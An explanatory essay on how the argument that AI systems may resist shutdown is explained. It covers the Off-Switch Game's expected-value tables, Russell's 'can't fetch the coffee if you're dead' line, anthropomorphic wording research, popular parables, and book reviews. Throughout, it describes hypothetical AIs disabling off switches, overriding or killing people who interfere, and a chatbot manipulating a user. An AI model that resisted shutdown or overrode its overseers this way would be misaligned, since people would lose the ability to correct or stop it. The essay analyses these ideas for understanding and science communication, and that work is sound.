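Even an AI that fully accepts the second goal could resist a press of the button. It detects the press through a camera or other sensor, which someone could feed a false signal. If stopping by mistake would have very bad consequences, the AI has a reason to disable any mechanism that could shut it down before it has checked that the press was real. To an observer, this looks like any other attempt to avoid shutdown.

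### When would a robot let someone press the button?

The comic's robot treats a button press only as something to prevent. In *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot is unsure what the person wants, so a press gives it useful information.

Suppose the robot has a plan that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person allows only good plans, waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best by waiting and leaving the switch alone.

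This depends on the robot's final goal as well as its uncertainty. If the robot wanted to calculate digits of pi whether or not anyone benefited, it would learn nothing about the value of its plan from the person's decision, and a press would only interrupt the calculation. The same would be true of the robot in "The Button" on the penalty reading. It already knows what it is trying to avoid, and the scientist's opinion matters to it only because it might lead to a press.

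The person's mistakes matter more to a robot that is confident in its plan. Suppose the person has probability *e* of stopping a good plan and the same probability of allowing a bad one. For the plan above, waiting is then worth 6 − 14*e*. The table compares that plan with one the robot is more confident in, which is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

| What the robot does | 60% likely to be good | 90% likely to be good |
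|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | −2 | 7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a person who never errs | 6 | 9 |
| Waits for a person who errs 10% of the time | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Waits for a person who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Waits for a person who errs 45% of the time | −0.3 | 4.05 |

With the less certain plan, the robot waits unless the person is wrong more than about 43% of the time. Above that rate, it switches itself off rather than fighting for control, because acting alone has a negative expected value. With the more certain plan, it stops waiting once the person's error rate passes about 18%. At 20%, acting at once has an expected value of 7 and waiting only 6.8, so the robot has a reason to bypass the person.

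The robot uses its own estimates of how good the plan is and how often the person errs, and either could be wrong. For example, a robot that is overconfident about its plan might mistake a sensible objection for human error and override the person when the off switch is most useful.

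## Does comparing shutdown with death help or mislead?

Stuart Russell used death to explain AI before the comic "The Button" did. His best-known line on the subject is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. "The Button" says "Death is our button." The two remarks sound alike but make different claims, and a listener who confuses them may accept or reject the argument about shutdown for the wrong reason.

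### A reason or an inherited drive

In Russell's example, a robot's only order is to fetch coffee, and "dead" means only that the coffee doesn't get fetched. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he wrote that a machine's self-preservation follows from having a purpose, and is neither innate nor put there by anyone. A short glossary entry, *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, adds two conditions: the machine understands that its shutdown means no coffee, and nobody has taken measures to prevent it from preserving itself.

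The comic's author was thinking of evolution. Ancestors who behaved as though death mattered passed on their genes, and people today avoid death without calculating what they would lose. On this view, training could leave an AI with a similar aversion. Hendrycks (2023) makes a related claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that AI agents that behave selfishly may be better able to persist under competition. This requires no planning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it has no concept of humans.

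The two claims lead to different predictions about what happens once the coffee has arrived. In a 2019 exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, said that the robot's self-preservation instinct would then disappear and its owner could turn it off. He meant this as an objection, but apart from the word "instinct" it accurately describes what Russell's reasoning implies for a single errand. An inherited aversion to being off would persist, just as a deer that has eaten its fill still runs from a wolf. The predictions also differ if a second robot is already on its way back with the coffee. The first robot then has little reason to protect itself, unless it has such an aversion.

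*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. Such a system would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to keep it running, which fear of death could not explain. However, Conitzer warns that the system might create other powerful AI systems before shutting down, to make sure that its shutdown succeeded.

Objections to one claim often don't answer the other. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, argues that AI systems will develop survival instincts only if people let them evolve through blind natural selection. He thinks today's development is more like domesticating animals, because designers select for friendliness and obedience. This is a serious reply to Hendrycks, although designers can select only for behaviour they observe. It does little to answer Russell, because the robot in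 his example did not evolve. Human Progress's summary of the essay, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, nevertheless treats instrumental convergence as an exaggerated analogy with living things. It also says that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control, which does bear on Russell's argument because it disputes what kind of goals developers will build.

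### What a literal reader adds

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 learns that the crew plan to disconnect it and kills most of them. When the surviving astronaut starts removing its memory modules, HAL says it is afraid. The killings would make sense for a machine that only wanted to finish its mission, but the pleading suggests that HAL doesn't want to die. A listener who has seen the film can easily hear the coffee line as a short version of that scene.

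| What the listener adds | Wrong conclusion | What the coffee argument supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | A robot that stays calm is safe | A calm robot has the same reason to resist |
| Consciousness | A machine without experiences cannot resist | The robot only has to compare outcomes |
| A survival instinct | The robot will accept shutdown if nobody builds the instinct in | The reason comes from the errand and ends with it |
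| A grievance | The robot attacks out of revenge, so kindness will prevent it | A person and a loose power cable are the same kind of obstacle |
| Permanence | Every switch-off is a total loss | An hour's pause makes the coffee an hour late, which may not matter |

Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, notes that people do extreme things to avoid death and asks why an advanced AI would not feel and act the same way. Russell's argument depends only on how the AI acts, not on whether it feels anything.

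The reverse mistake is to conclude that a machine will not resist shutdown because it is not alive. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, comes close to this. Its subheading says that AI never needed to evolve and so did not develop the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. That would be a good answer to the claim that AI inherits such an instinct. In the 2019 exchange, Russell replied with a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best policy in this model is to press the button, even though the robot has no hatred and no survival instinct.

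Zador answered that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation would have many other ways to protect its switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. Russell's model shows that a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown without having emotions, but it can't show that violence would be a real robot's best method, because it leaves out the costs Zador mentions. Zador's alternatives included an impenetrable force field around the off switch, but Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

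Geoffrey Hinton's wording has invited the same confusion. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes him telling an audience that AI systems "want to survive like we do." When the magazine asked him whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct, he answered with the coffee argument, saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals would realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. "Like we do" is a poor summary of that argument. Public accounts of models resisting shutdown have also sometimes described a will to survive without mentioning that researchers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs.

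The essay then cites Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who holds that a system can care about its existence only if it has something like a body, whose parts depend on each other and fall apart without constant upkeep. Today's language models have no such body, since nothing a chatbot writes determines whether it holds together. The essay infers that self-preservation has to be the core goal and can't be a subgoal. Di Paolo may be right about caring, but a chess program protects its king without caring about it in his sense. So his account rules out the deer's kind of self-preservation but not the coffee robot's.

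Melanie Mitchell's objection in the same essay addresses the argument more directly. She says that a person who goes to get coffee doesn't try to accumulate the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them, so the argument assumes something false about how intelligence works. Thorstad's point about robbing a bank is similar. There is real disagreement about whether AI systems will also have other aims that restrain them. A speaker who has just used the word "dead" may never get to that disagreement, because the audience is still wondering whether machines can be afraid.

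### The coffee line without "dead"

In the 2016 article, Russell wrote that "the machine cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead." A robot sent for coffee, he continued, would therefore have a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even kill anyone who might interfere. The first part of that passage could be rewritten like this:

A robot sent to fetch coffee can't deliver it if someone switches the robot off first. If the robot can work this out and can reach its own off switch, it has a reason to disable the switch, provided that doing so is less likely to prevent the delivery than leaving the switch alone. It no longer has that reason after it delivers the coffee.

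The new version includes the conditions and an end point, and it gives readers no reason to think about fear. Readers can also see where to object. Someone might sensibly say that a coffee robot shouldn't be able to reach its switch, whereas objecting that "robots aren't alive" wouldn't address the argument.

On the other hand, the replacement takes 63 words instead of eight, and people are unlikely to repeat it in conversation. Everyone also knows that dead people can't run errands, so the word "dead" lets listeners draw the inference themselves and enjoy the joke. For a speaker who has time for only one sentence, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're switched off" is a reasonable compromise, since it is less funny but lets listeners draw the same inference.

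In Russell's lecture slides, a robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee, that it can't do so if it is dead, and that it must therefore disable its off switch. This short version leaves out two premises the conclusion needs, that someone might use the switch and that disabling it is the best available response. The reasoning is also in the first person, which gives the robot an inner voice and makes it easier to imagine someone inside who is worried.

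His TED talk handled this better. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) also spoke as the robot, but according to the VoiceTube transcript, the robot asks how it might fail to fetch the coffee and answers that someone might switch it off. Only afterwards did he offer the line about being dead as the one thing to remember, so the audience had already heard what "dead" stood for. People who repeat the line usually leave out that explanation, and even a careful retelling can mislead. *You Can't Fetch the Coffee If You're Dead*, a popular summary of Russell's book, explains the subgoal correctly but then says that self-preservation is critical because there's not much you can do once you're dead.

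Another option is to start with a danger other than the off switch. RealClearMarkets' *AI's HAL 9000 Problem and What It Portends for the Future* (2026) describes a robot that looks both ways before crossing the street because a truck would interfere with delivering the coffee. Few readers will assume that the robot feels hostile toward trucks. The speaker can then explain that a person trying to switch the robot off would interfere with the delivery in the same way.

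### Does human-like wording change opinions?

Calling a shut-down AI "dead" is an extreme case of anthropomorphic language, which attributes human capacities to machines. Critics object to much milder examples. The linguist Emily Bender has criticised the term "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements because it suggests that the model perceives things. Others worry that such words make people overestimate AI and then rely on it for serious decisions, as when police use facial recognition.

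These criticisms assume that the wording affects what people believe. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested that assumption with US residents who had no background in computer science or AI. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, which left 815 of 900 people.

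Of these, 718 read neutral explanations of either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The remaining 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI so that the researchers could check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

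The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, replacement of human workers, the effectiveness of safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society. Most effects of wording were tiny. The two middle columns of the table show the extra change among people who read the anthropomorphic version, calculated from the rounded averages.

| Outcome and scale | Effect of wording, language models | Effect of wording, recommendation systems | Bayes factor for no effect, both combined | Change after the text on dangers |
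|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's responsibility for harm (rank 1–3, 1 = most) | −0.06 | +0.04 | 7.32 | −0.07 |
| Loss of control (five-point) | +0.12 | −0.06 | 7.14 | −0.14 |
| Replacement of workers (0–1) | +0.03 | −0.01 | 9.17 | 0.00 |
| Confidence in safety testing (five-point) | −0.09 | +0.03 | 7.96 | −0.32 |
| Positive effect on society (five-point) | 0.00 | +0.05 | 8.21 | −0.40 |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The 7.14 for loss of control means the results were about seven times as probable if wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. They treated values above 3 as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

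This result depends on which effects the researchers considered plausible. For the five-point questions, they assumed that any real effects would be spread around zero with a standard deviation of half a point. The results are therefore evidence against effects of about that size, but much weaker evidence against an effect of a tenth of a point. For language models alone, the Bayes factor on loss of control was 1.94, which is inconclusive, and it fell to 1.09 when the researchers halved the assumed spread. Combining the technologies also averages a small rise with a small fall. Language models are closer than film recommendations to the systems people worry about losing control of, so the experiment does not rule out a small effect where it would matter most.

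The text on dangers did change opinions. On average, its readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points less favourably than before, a tenth of the scale's range, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. The evidence on loss of control was inconclusive, and the apparent fall of 0.14 is misleading because people responded to stronger statements after reading than before. The earlier statements were mild, such as that humans may rely too much on AI, while the later ones included that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, but least among those who had read about dangers. This suggests the text may have made them more worried about control, but Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison.

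They conclude that a text's substance may matter more than its style. This is plausible, but the articles on dangers differed from the others in subject, tone and evidence all at once, and still contained anthropomorphic language. The researchers also asked everyone to describe a chatbot conversation before and after reading. They report strong evidence that the text on dangers led people to use more anthropomorphic language, but the Bayes factor they print is 2.671, below their own threshold for even moderate evidence.

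The experiment covered one session, and Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure could have a larger effect. Participants recruited online are also not typical of the public in age or education. The survey measured opinions, which is a more serious limit for the coffee line. People who agree that humans may be unable to turn AI off would give the same answer whether they followed Russell's reasoning or imagined a frightened machine. None of the matched texts was an argument about shutdown, so the results don't show whether "dead" or "wants" helps people understand such an argument.

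### Is "wants" accurate?

The best defence of goal language is that it is the shortest accurate description of a system that plans. "The robot wants coffee" can mean that the program predicts the results of its available actions, ranks them by whether coffee arrives, and carries out the best one. The phrase also helps people predict what the robot will do, such as take the stairs if the lift is broken. *The Off-Switch Game* uses "wants" in this way for a robot whose choices maximise a person's benefit, and the mathematics would be the same if the robot had no inner life.

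Removing such language can make an explanation less accurate. One way Hou and colleagues edited text was to present AI as a tool that people use, changing "the model performs a task" to "the model is used to perform a task". That wording is accurate for a film recommendation but not for a robot that disables its own switch, because nobody is using the robot to do that.

Critics answer that the word assumes what the speaker needs to show. Russell can stipulate that the coffee robot in a thought experiment plans, but nobody can settle by definition whether a chatbot does. Mitchell suspects that fluent language creates the illusion of planning. People don't worry that Sora, a program that generates videos, will protect itself from shutdown to finish a video, and she thinks this is because it doesn't talk to them. Alexander Turner, who argues that training with reward need not produce a system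 that aims at reward, has a related complaint about how researchers discuss goals. He often agreed with Russell, but warned in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, written under the name TurnTrout, that the 2019 exchange might disorient a newcomer.

The critics are right about existing systems, where "wants" should be a testable claim. If a model resists shutdown only while its task is unfinished, and stops resisting when another system takes over the task, goal language describes it well. If it makes the same pleas whatever the task, it may be repeating a familiar story about robots. For Russell's imaginary robot, "wants" is harmless once the speaker has defined it. "Fears" is harder to justify, because a robot that feared being off would still resist shutdown after delivering the coffee.

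## What do paperclips, genies and gorillas each explain?

Russell's coffee robot is one of the few popular stories about AI risk that is about shutdown. Most others explain a different step of the argument, such as how a goal can go wrong or why a more intelligent opponent would win. Few explain instrumental convergence, so a listener can know several of these stories without having heard why systems with quite different goals might all resist being switched off.

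| Story | Step it explains | What it leaves out | Usual literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Midas, or a genie | People can state a goal badly | Any reason to resist correction | A malicious spirit twists the wish |
| The Sorcerer's Apprentice | A task can run on after its owner wants it to stop | Planning, and any reason to resist | A stupid machine |
| Evolution and contraception | Training for one thing can produce a system that pursues another | Why the other goal would be dangerous | AI will have animal appetites |
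| Gorillas | The more intelligent species controls the other's future | Why AI would use its power against people | A rival species |
| A stronger chess player | One can predict a defeat without predicting the moves | Why there is a contest at all | An opponent who enjoys winning |
| Aliens on their way | Powerful newcomers may not share human values | That people build and test AI themselves | An invasion |
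| An anthill on a building site | Harm doesn't require hatred | That people, unlike ants, can interfere | AI looks down on people |
| The paperclip maximiser | A capable system can pursue a worthless goal | How it came to have that goal | A stupid machine, or a careless order |

### Wishes and appetites

In the Greek myth, King Midas asks the god Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold, and then finds he can't eat. In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), which many people know from Disney's *Fantasia*, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't stop it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves keep fetching water. By 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener was using the apprentice story to warn about automation, and Russell has used Midas in his talks.

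King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice both get what they asked for and regret it. But Dionysus lets Midas wash the gift away in a river, and the sorcerer comes home and stops the broom with a few words. If badly stated goals were the whole problem, developers could undo their mistakes too. The apprentice's story would be closer to the argument about shutdown if the broom had barred the door to keep the sorcerer from stopping its work.

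The genie analogy suggests malice, because in many jokes the genie looks for a loophole in the wish. Listeners may conclude that a kinder genie or a more carefully worded wish would solve the problem. But an AI system could understand that Midas didn't want his food turned to gold and still pursue only gold.

The comparison with evolution is about goals that nobody stated. Contraception is the usual example of how far people have departed from what natural selection favoured. Yudkowsky was writing about the comparison on his blog by 2007, well before Soares's version about apes and genes. Transformer's *Book Review* praises a version about artificial sweeteners. Someone who knew only the principle of natural selection would not have expected it to produce a species that invents calorie-free sweeteners.

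Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that no engineer could pause evolution, check how it was going and change it. The objection weakens the comparison as a forecast, but the comparison still illustrates how a result can differ from its target. It doesn't explain why the difference would be dangerous, since a couple who use contraception act against what natural selection favors without threatening anyone.

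### Contests that humans lose

Russell named the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas' future now depends on what humans allow. The story explains a gap in power. It doesn't explain why the stronger side would use that power, and listeners often supply a reason from what they know about animals, such as a struggle for dominance.

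Transformer's reviewer, Shakeel Hashim, asked why humans keep monkeys around if a superior intelligence would get rid of inferior ones. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of primate species, largely because people have valued timber and farmland more than the animals' habitats. This reply explains more than the original story does. Timber and farmland are useful for many purposes, so people with very different aims clear the same forest.

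Chess explains why someone might expect to lose to a more intelligent opponent without knowing how. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 using Garry Kasparov, who had recently retired as the world's top player. The Elo rating system estimates results from the players' ratings, without predicting any moves. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above about 99%.

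However, the two sides in chess start with equal forces. If a strong engine started without its queen, a grandmaster with plenty of time would expect to win. Kraus similarly argues that intelligence in AI isn't the same as power, and suggests that people could use other AI systems to monitor a dangerous one. The chess story doesn't cover how the resources of people and AI would compare.

In a 2014 newspaper article, Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other scientists asked what people would do if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. The story is mainly about preparing in time, though it also suggests that the newcomers' values might be strange. Bostrom argued in 2012 that an AI could be stranger than aliens, because evolved aliens would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring, whereas an AI need not care about any of them. A forum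 user, jcp29, proposed his passage as a message for policymakers.

Today's chatbots are evidence against the comparison with aliens. Collier notes in *More Was Possible* that developers train them on human writing, and that their misbehaviour has often had familiar human motives. Her example is "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and flew into a jealous rage when it failed. Future systems could still turn out stranger, but we can't conclude that from a story about aliens.

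### How the paperclip story loses its point

Bostrom (2003) introduced the paperclip maximiser in print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* traces the idea to conversations between him and Yudkowsky around that time, and says many people wrongly imagine that someone told the AI to make paperclips. According to the entry, the intended lesson was that people give an AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary. A revision of the entry replaces the paperclips with "molecular squiggles", which nobody would think someone had asked an AI to make.

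The popular reading has some basis, because Bostrom attributed the paperclip goal to well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing the system. Either version shows that a very capable system could have a worthless goal. Whether the story also explains instrumental convergence depends on how the speaker tells it.

In the short version of the paperclip story, someone tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the world into paperclips. This version makes the danger seem to come from the choice of paperclips as the goal, so a listener can reasonably answer that nobody would give such an order, or that the makers should have picked a sensible goal.

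Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* quotes a version of the paperclip story that includes the missing reason. The AI realises that humans might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it would do better without humans. The same reasoning applies to an AI developing cancer treatments, because it can't develop them if it is switched off. Listeners can then see that a sensible goal doesn't remove the reason to resist. They can still object, as Thorstad does, that a system with other values would not act on that reason.

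An older entry, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, gives two more examples that look alike but illustrate different problems. In the first, an AI that wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might convert all available matter into computer processors. Together with the paperclip story, this example shows that unrelated goals can lead to the same demand for resources. In the second, an AI told to increase the number of smiles rearranges people's faces. As in the King Midas story, the harm comes from the goal itself and would disappear if the goal were different.

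The same test works on the anthill analogy. In 2015 Hawking described ants in the way of a hydroelectric project, and Elon Musk later used a road instead. If the speaker mentions only the road, the story explains indifference. If the speaker adds other builders who want a school and a reservoir on the same land, the story also explains why different goals can require the same resources. Neither version explains why an AI would resist shutdown, because ants can't stop a bulldozer and the builders have no reason to fear them.

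Chess can also help explain instrumental goals. A chess engine guards its queen because the queen helps it win, so guarding the queen is an instrumental goal. In losing chess, a variant in which players try to get rid of all their pieces, a good engine gives its queen away. Extra computing time would help both engines, even though they have opposite aims. The queen example shows only how a goal produces a subgoal, so a speaker also needs the second game to show that some subgoals are useful for many goals.

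### The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the most prominent recent attempt to explain AI risk through stories. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Each chapter opens with a parable, and the book uses many of the stock comparisons.

In one parable, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes at length, gods compete by sponsoring species. Two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that he has nearly won. The others point out that his apes have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god objects that a species can't think its way into orbit, because its metabolism would have to produce rocket fuel. The reader knows that humans reached the moon, so the objection sounds foolish, and the idea that a computer is harmless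 because it has no hands may sound foolish too. Like the gorilla problem, the parable explains how intelligence can give a species power. The motive comes from the rules of the game, in which every god is trying to dominate the board.

In another parable, alien birds discuss how many stones a nest should contain. The book later argues that an AI with strange goals would not happen to create a future full of flourishing people, just as humans don't happen to build houses with a prime number of stones. The comparison puts the reader in the AI's position, which helps explain its indifference without portraying it as cruel or stupid.

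The example also has two weaknesses. Among numbers near 10,000, about one in nine is prime, so a house with roughly that many stones would satisfy the birds fairly often by luck. Human flourishing presumably requires much more to go right, but the example doesn't show that. Also, people who don't care about prime numbers have no reason to demolish houses that happen to have a prime number of stones. Explaining why indifference would be fatal also requires assuming that the AI wants something people are using or could interfere with.

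A third set of stories concerns Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, presented as a toy example, a superintelligent Mink cages humans and makes them chat happily all day. In the second, it prefers artificial conversation partners and kills the humans. In the third, meaningless strings of text satisfy it more than conversation does, and in the last, it prefers angry partners.

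The Mink series comes close to explaining instrumental convergence, because Mink has a different goal in each version and people lose control every time. As Astral Codex Ten retells it, however, the series is about how unpredictable the goals are. It includes little of the reasoning common to every version beyond a remark that Mink will go after what it wants and crush anyone in its way. Adding a sentence to each version about what Mink would lose if its makers switched it off would show why the endings are so similar.

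Hashim found the same gap in the book as a whole. He thought it explained well why a superintelligence might have strange goals, but not why those goals would necessarily lead to human extermination. The book spends most of its effort on misalignment, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wondered whether that was the step most people doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue that strange goals would lead to extermination. Collier lists five replies they give in one chapter, including replies to the ideas that an AI might trade with people or keep them as pets. But she also quotes them saying that they could have ended the chapter after the comparison with stones.

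Reviewers disagreed about the storytelling itself:

- Alexander called the parables cute and would recommend the book to ordinary people as an introduction. He disliked its longer story about Sable, an AI that takes over the world, because each dramatic twist gives readers another chance to decide that it sounds crazy.
- Hashim thought the parables often made their point but were "needlessly self-referential", and he found the prose a chore.
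- Grace Byron, whom Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025) identifies as the Washington Post's reviewer, wrote that the parables "sometimes read like gibberish". In the excerpt printed as Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, she also complained that they talk both down and up to the reader.
- Collier found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts, with examples that "don't quite make sense", and advised newcomers to read the posts instead.
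- Publishers Weekly, according to Wikipedia's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the book an urgent warning but found some of its parables and analogies less effective than others.
- *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the writing throughout and the audiobook narrator's performance of the parables. Its author is a fan of Yudkowsky's fiction and disputes the book's unqualified title.

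Miller (2025), in *Book Review*, answered the book with a parable of his own, in which an adventurer in a ruined desert building finds a sealed brass vessel. In the subtitle, he says that the cause of AI safety deserves better. When he later reposted the review as Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, he described an experiment that had changed his mind on one point, though not about the book's prose. Models that gave positive judgements about 74% of the time did so only 3% of the time when told that such judgements would bring "punishment". Miller concluded that these models steer by expected consequences, which he called a gesture toward having a goal.

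These reviews can't establish whether the parables work for newcomers. Several reviewers already knew the argument well, and Collier says she can't guess whether the intended readers will find the book convincing. Hashim disliked the style but says it may appeal to the general public.

### Plain talk

David Harket's *Too Many Metaphors*, a post on LessWrong, objects to presenting the argument mainly through metaphor. Harket had been reading about AI safety for a research project and found orthogonality and instrumental convergence immediately clear. He then listened to a four-hour debate in which Yudkowsky compared advanced AI to European settlers in America, who wanted gold and for whom the deaths of Native Americans were part of getting it. Harket saw the point of the comparison but thought that metaphors obscured most of the discussion. Members of his project group, who had read less,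 treated such comparisons and talk of nanobots as reasons to dismiss the whole subject.

His own attempt at plain talk went wrong at first. He told his father about misaligned AI, the limits of current alignment methods, and the unintended consequences of large-scale optimisation. His father took this as a warning about bad people, and concluded that giving powerful tools to people with different values was risky but not an existential risk.

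Harket then explained that an AI's own goals could be the danger even if nobody involved was malicious. He added that people who build a highway over an anthill don't hate the ants. He reports that this helped and concludes that analogies work best when they support a precise concept instead of replacing it.

The episode gives limited support to his complaint, since the explanation without a metaphor failed and the one with a metaphor succeeded. The correction and the anthill also came at the same time, so either could have made the difference. Harket does not report asking his father to explain the argument back, so his father could have learned from the anthill that an AI might be indifferent without learning why it would resist shutdown.

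Harket had summarised the problem by saying that current "utility functions" do not treat humans as morally valuable. One commenter pointed out that the public doesn't know the term, and that experts know today's AI systems have no utility function in the technical sense. Harket agreed he could have been more precise and offered a plainer sentence about what developers train AI systems to pursue. Another reader said metaphors and parables had helped them a lot with completely new ideas. A third, who had studied the subject for more than a year, couldn't get it across even to friends from a university IT faculty. The main obstacle for those friends may have been something other than vocabulary or metaphor.

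*The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* starts from the same problem but gives different advice. "Yud" is short for Yudkowsky, and the title means that putting an expert's essay into easy words doesn't make it a good explanation for laypeople. The author thinks writers often shorten the text without considering which ideas the listener needs. They forget to adapt unfamiliar concepts, keep distracting details, or compress the argument until it no longer sounds like a person talking.

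A campaign poster illustrates the second mistake. It was meant to distinguish an AI that does one thing from an artificial general intelligence, which can do many, but the author's partner thought it showed an AI that makes chess AIs. AI Impacts makes the third mistake in a summary, where it says that an orangutan uses a stick to "control juice" while humans control the orangutan, and then asks whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The author prefers to explain that humans dominate chimpanzees because of intelligence, and then ask whether chimps are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

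One reader found the question about inventing humans more direct, because people are now inventing AI. Another called it silly, since orangutans did not invent humans, and thought human evolution was no evidence about AI. The chimpanzee version is easier to follow, but it still explains only a gap in power.

The author also rebuilt another AI Impacts summary in four steps. People have usually developed technology by understanding how it works, but AI systems learn to produce the desired results without anyone telling them how. They could therefore behave in unexpected and unwanted ways, which could be catastrophic if they were powerful. This argument is clear without a metaphor, but it leaves out goals. The same reasoning would therefore apply to a poorly understood chemical plant, and a listener might reasonably suggest switching the system off.

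In the replies, a drama teacher who regularly deals with about a hundred people guessed that ten of them would understand such explanations in twenty seconds, which the author was willing to believe. Another reader proposed an easier message, that AI would let dictators rule without keeping anyone else happy, and asked if it wouldn't lead to the same policies. It might, but the proposal gives up understanding for persuasion, since people who accepted the message would believe what Harket's father believed after the first explanation.

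All of this advice comes from practitioners' judgement, not measurement. Harket calls his observation anecdotal, and the author of the "Simple English" post had not rigorously tested the rewritten versions. The post does offer a useful check, which is to imagine how a listener would summarise the explanation if it had succeeded. For Harket's father, the explanation might begin like this:

Suppose one company asks an AI to shorten delivery times and another asks one to design medicines, and nobody means any harm. Neither AI can do its job if someone switches it off, and both could do more with extra computers. So each has a reason to avoid being switched off and to get more computers, even though nobody asked it to and the two jobs are unrelated.

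If he then said that the danger was a dishonest company, he would have missed the point. But if he said that any sensible company would make sure it could always switch its AI off, he would have understood why the AI would resist and be asking whether it could.

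## What do comics and animation add to a written explanation?

An artist could draw the two companies from the explanation for Harket's father as two rows of panels. In the top row, an AI plans delivery routes, someone reaches for its off switch, and parcels pile up in a warehouse. In the bottom row, an AI designs medicines, someone reaches for its off switch, and a laboratory bench stays empty. Because only the middle panels match, a reader can see almost at once that the two systems have different goals but the same reason to avoid the switch.

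Farinella (2018) points out in *The potential of comics in science communication* that panels divide a process into parts, and that readers can return to an earlier panel when a later one changes its meaning. This suits an argument with one hard step. The artist can give a whole panel to the moment when the robot compares finishing its task with being switched off, and readers can look at it for as long as they need. An animation moves on whether or not viewers have followed, unless they think to pause it.

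A panel can also show two viewpoints at once, whereas a writer has to describe them one after the other. For example, a panel could show an owner in a doorway watching a seemingly helpful robot tidy up, while a screen on the robot's back, which the reader can see but the owner can't, ranks "hide the off switch, then finish tidying" above "finish tidying".

Pictures are much worse at conveying conditions. A drawing of the delivery robot cutting the wire to its off switch doesn't show that the robot would have left the wire alone if cutting it had been riskier. The artist could show this by drawing 100 small robots for each choice, with ten switched off among those that leave the wire alone and two broken down among those that cut it, then repeating the drawing with 12 broken down. But this would interrupt the story with a chart.

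"As if" is also hard to draw. A writer can say that a robot acts as if it wanted to survive, but a cartoonist will usually give it a thought balloon. As Farinella notes, readers have to interpret almost everything in a comic, including the balloon. They know the balloon isn't a real object in the scene, but they have no convention for deciding whether the robot has thoughts. A list of options on a screen would avoid this problem but be less funny.

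### Blobs, sugar and a bitten finger

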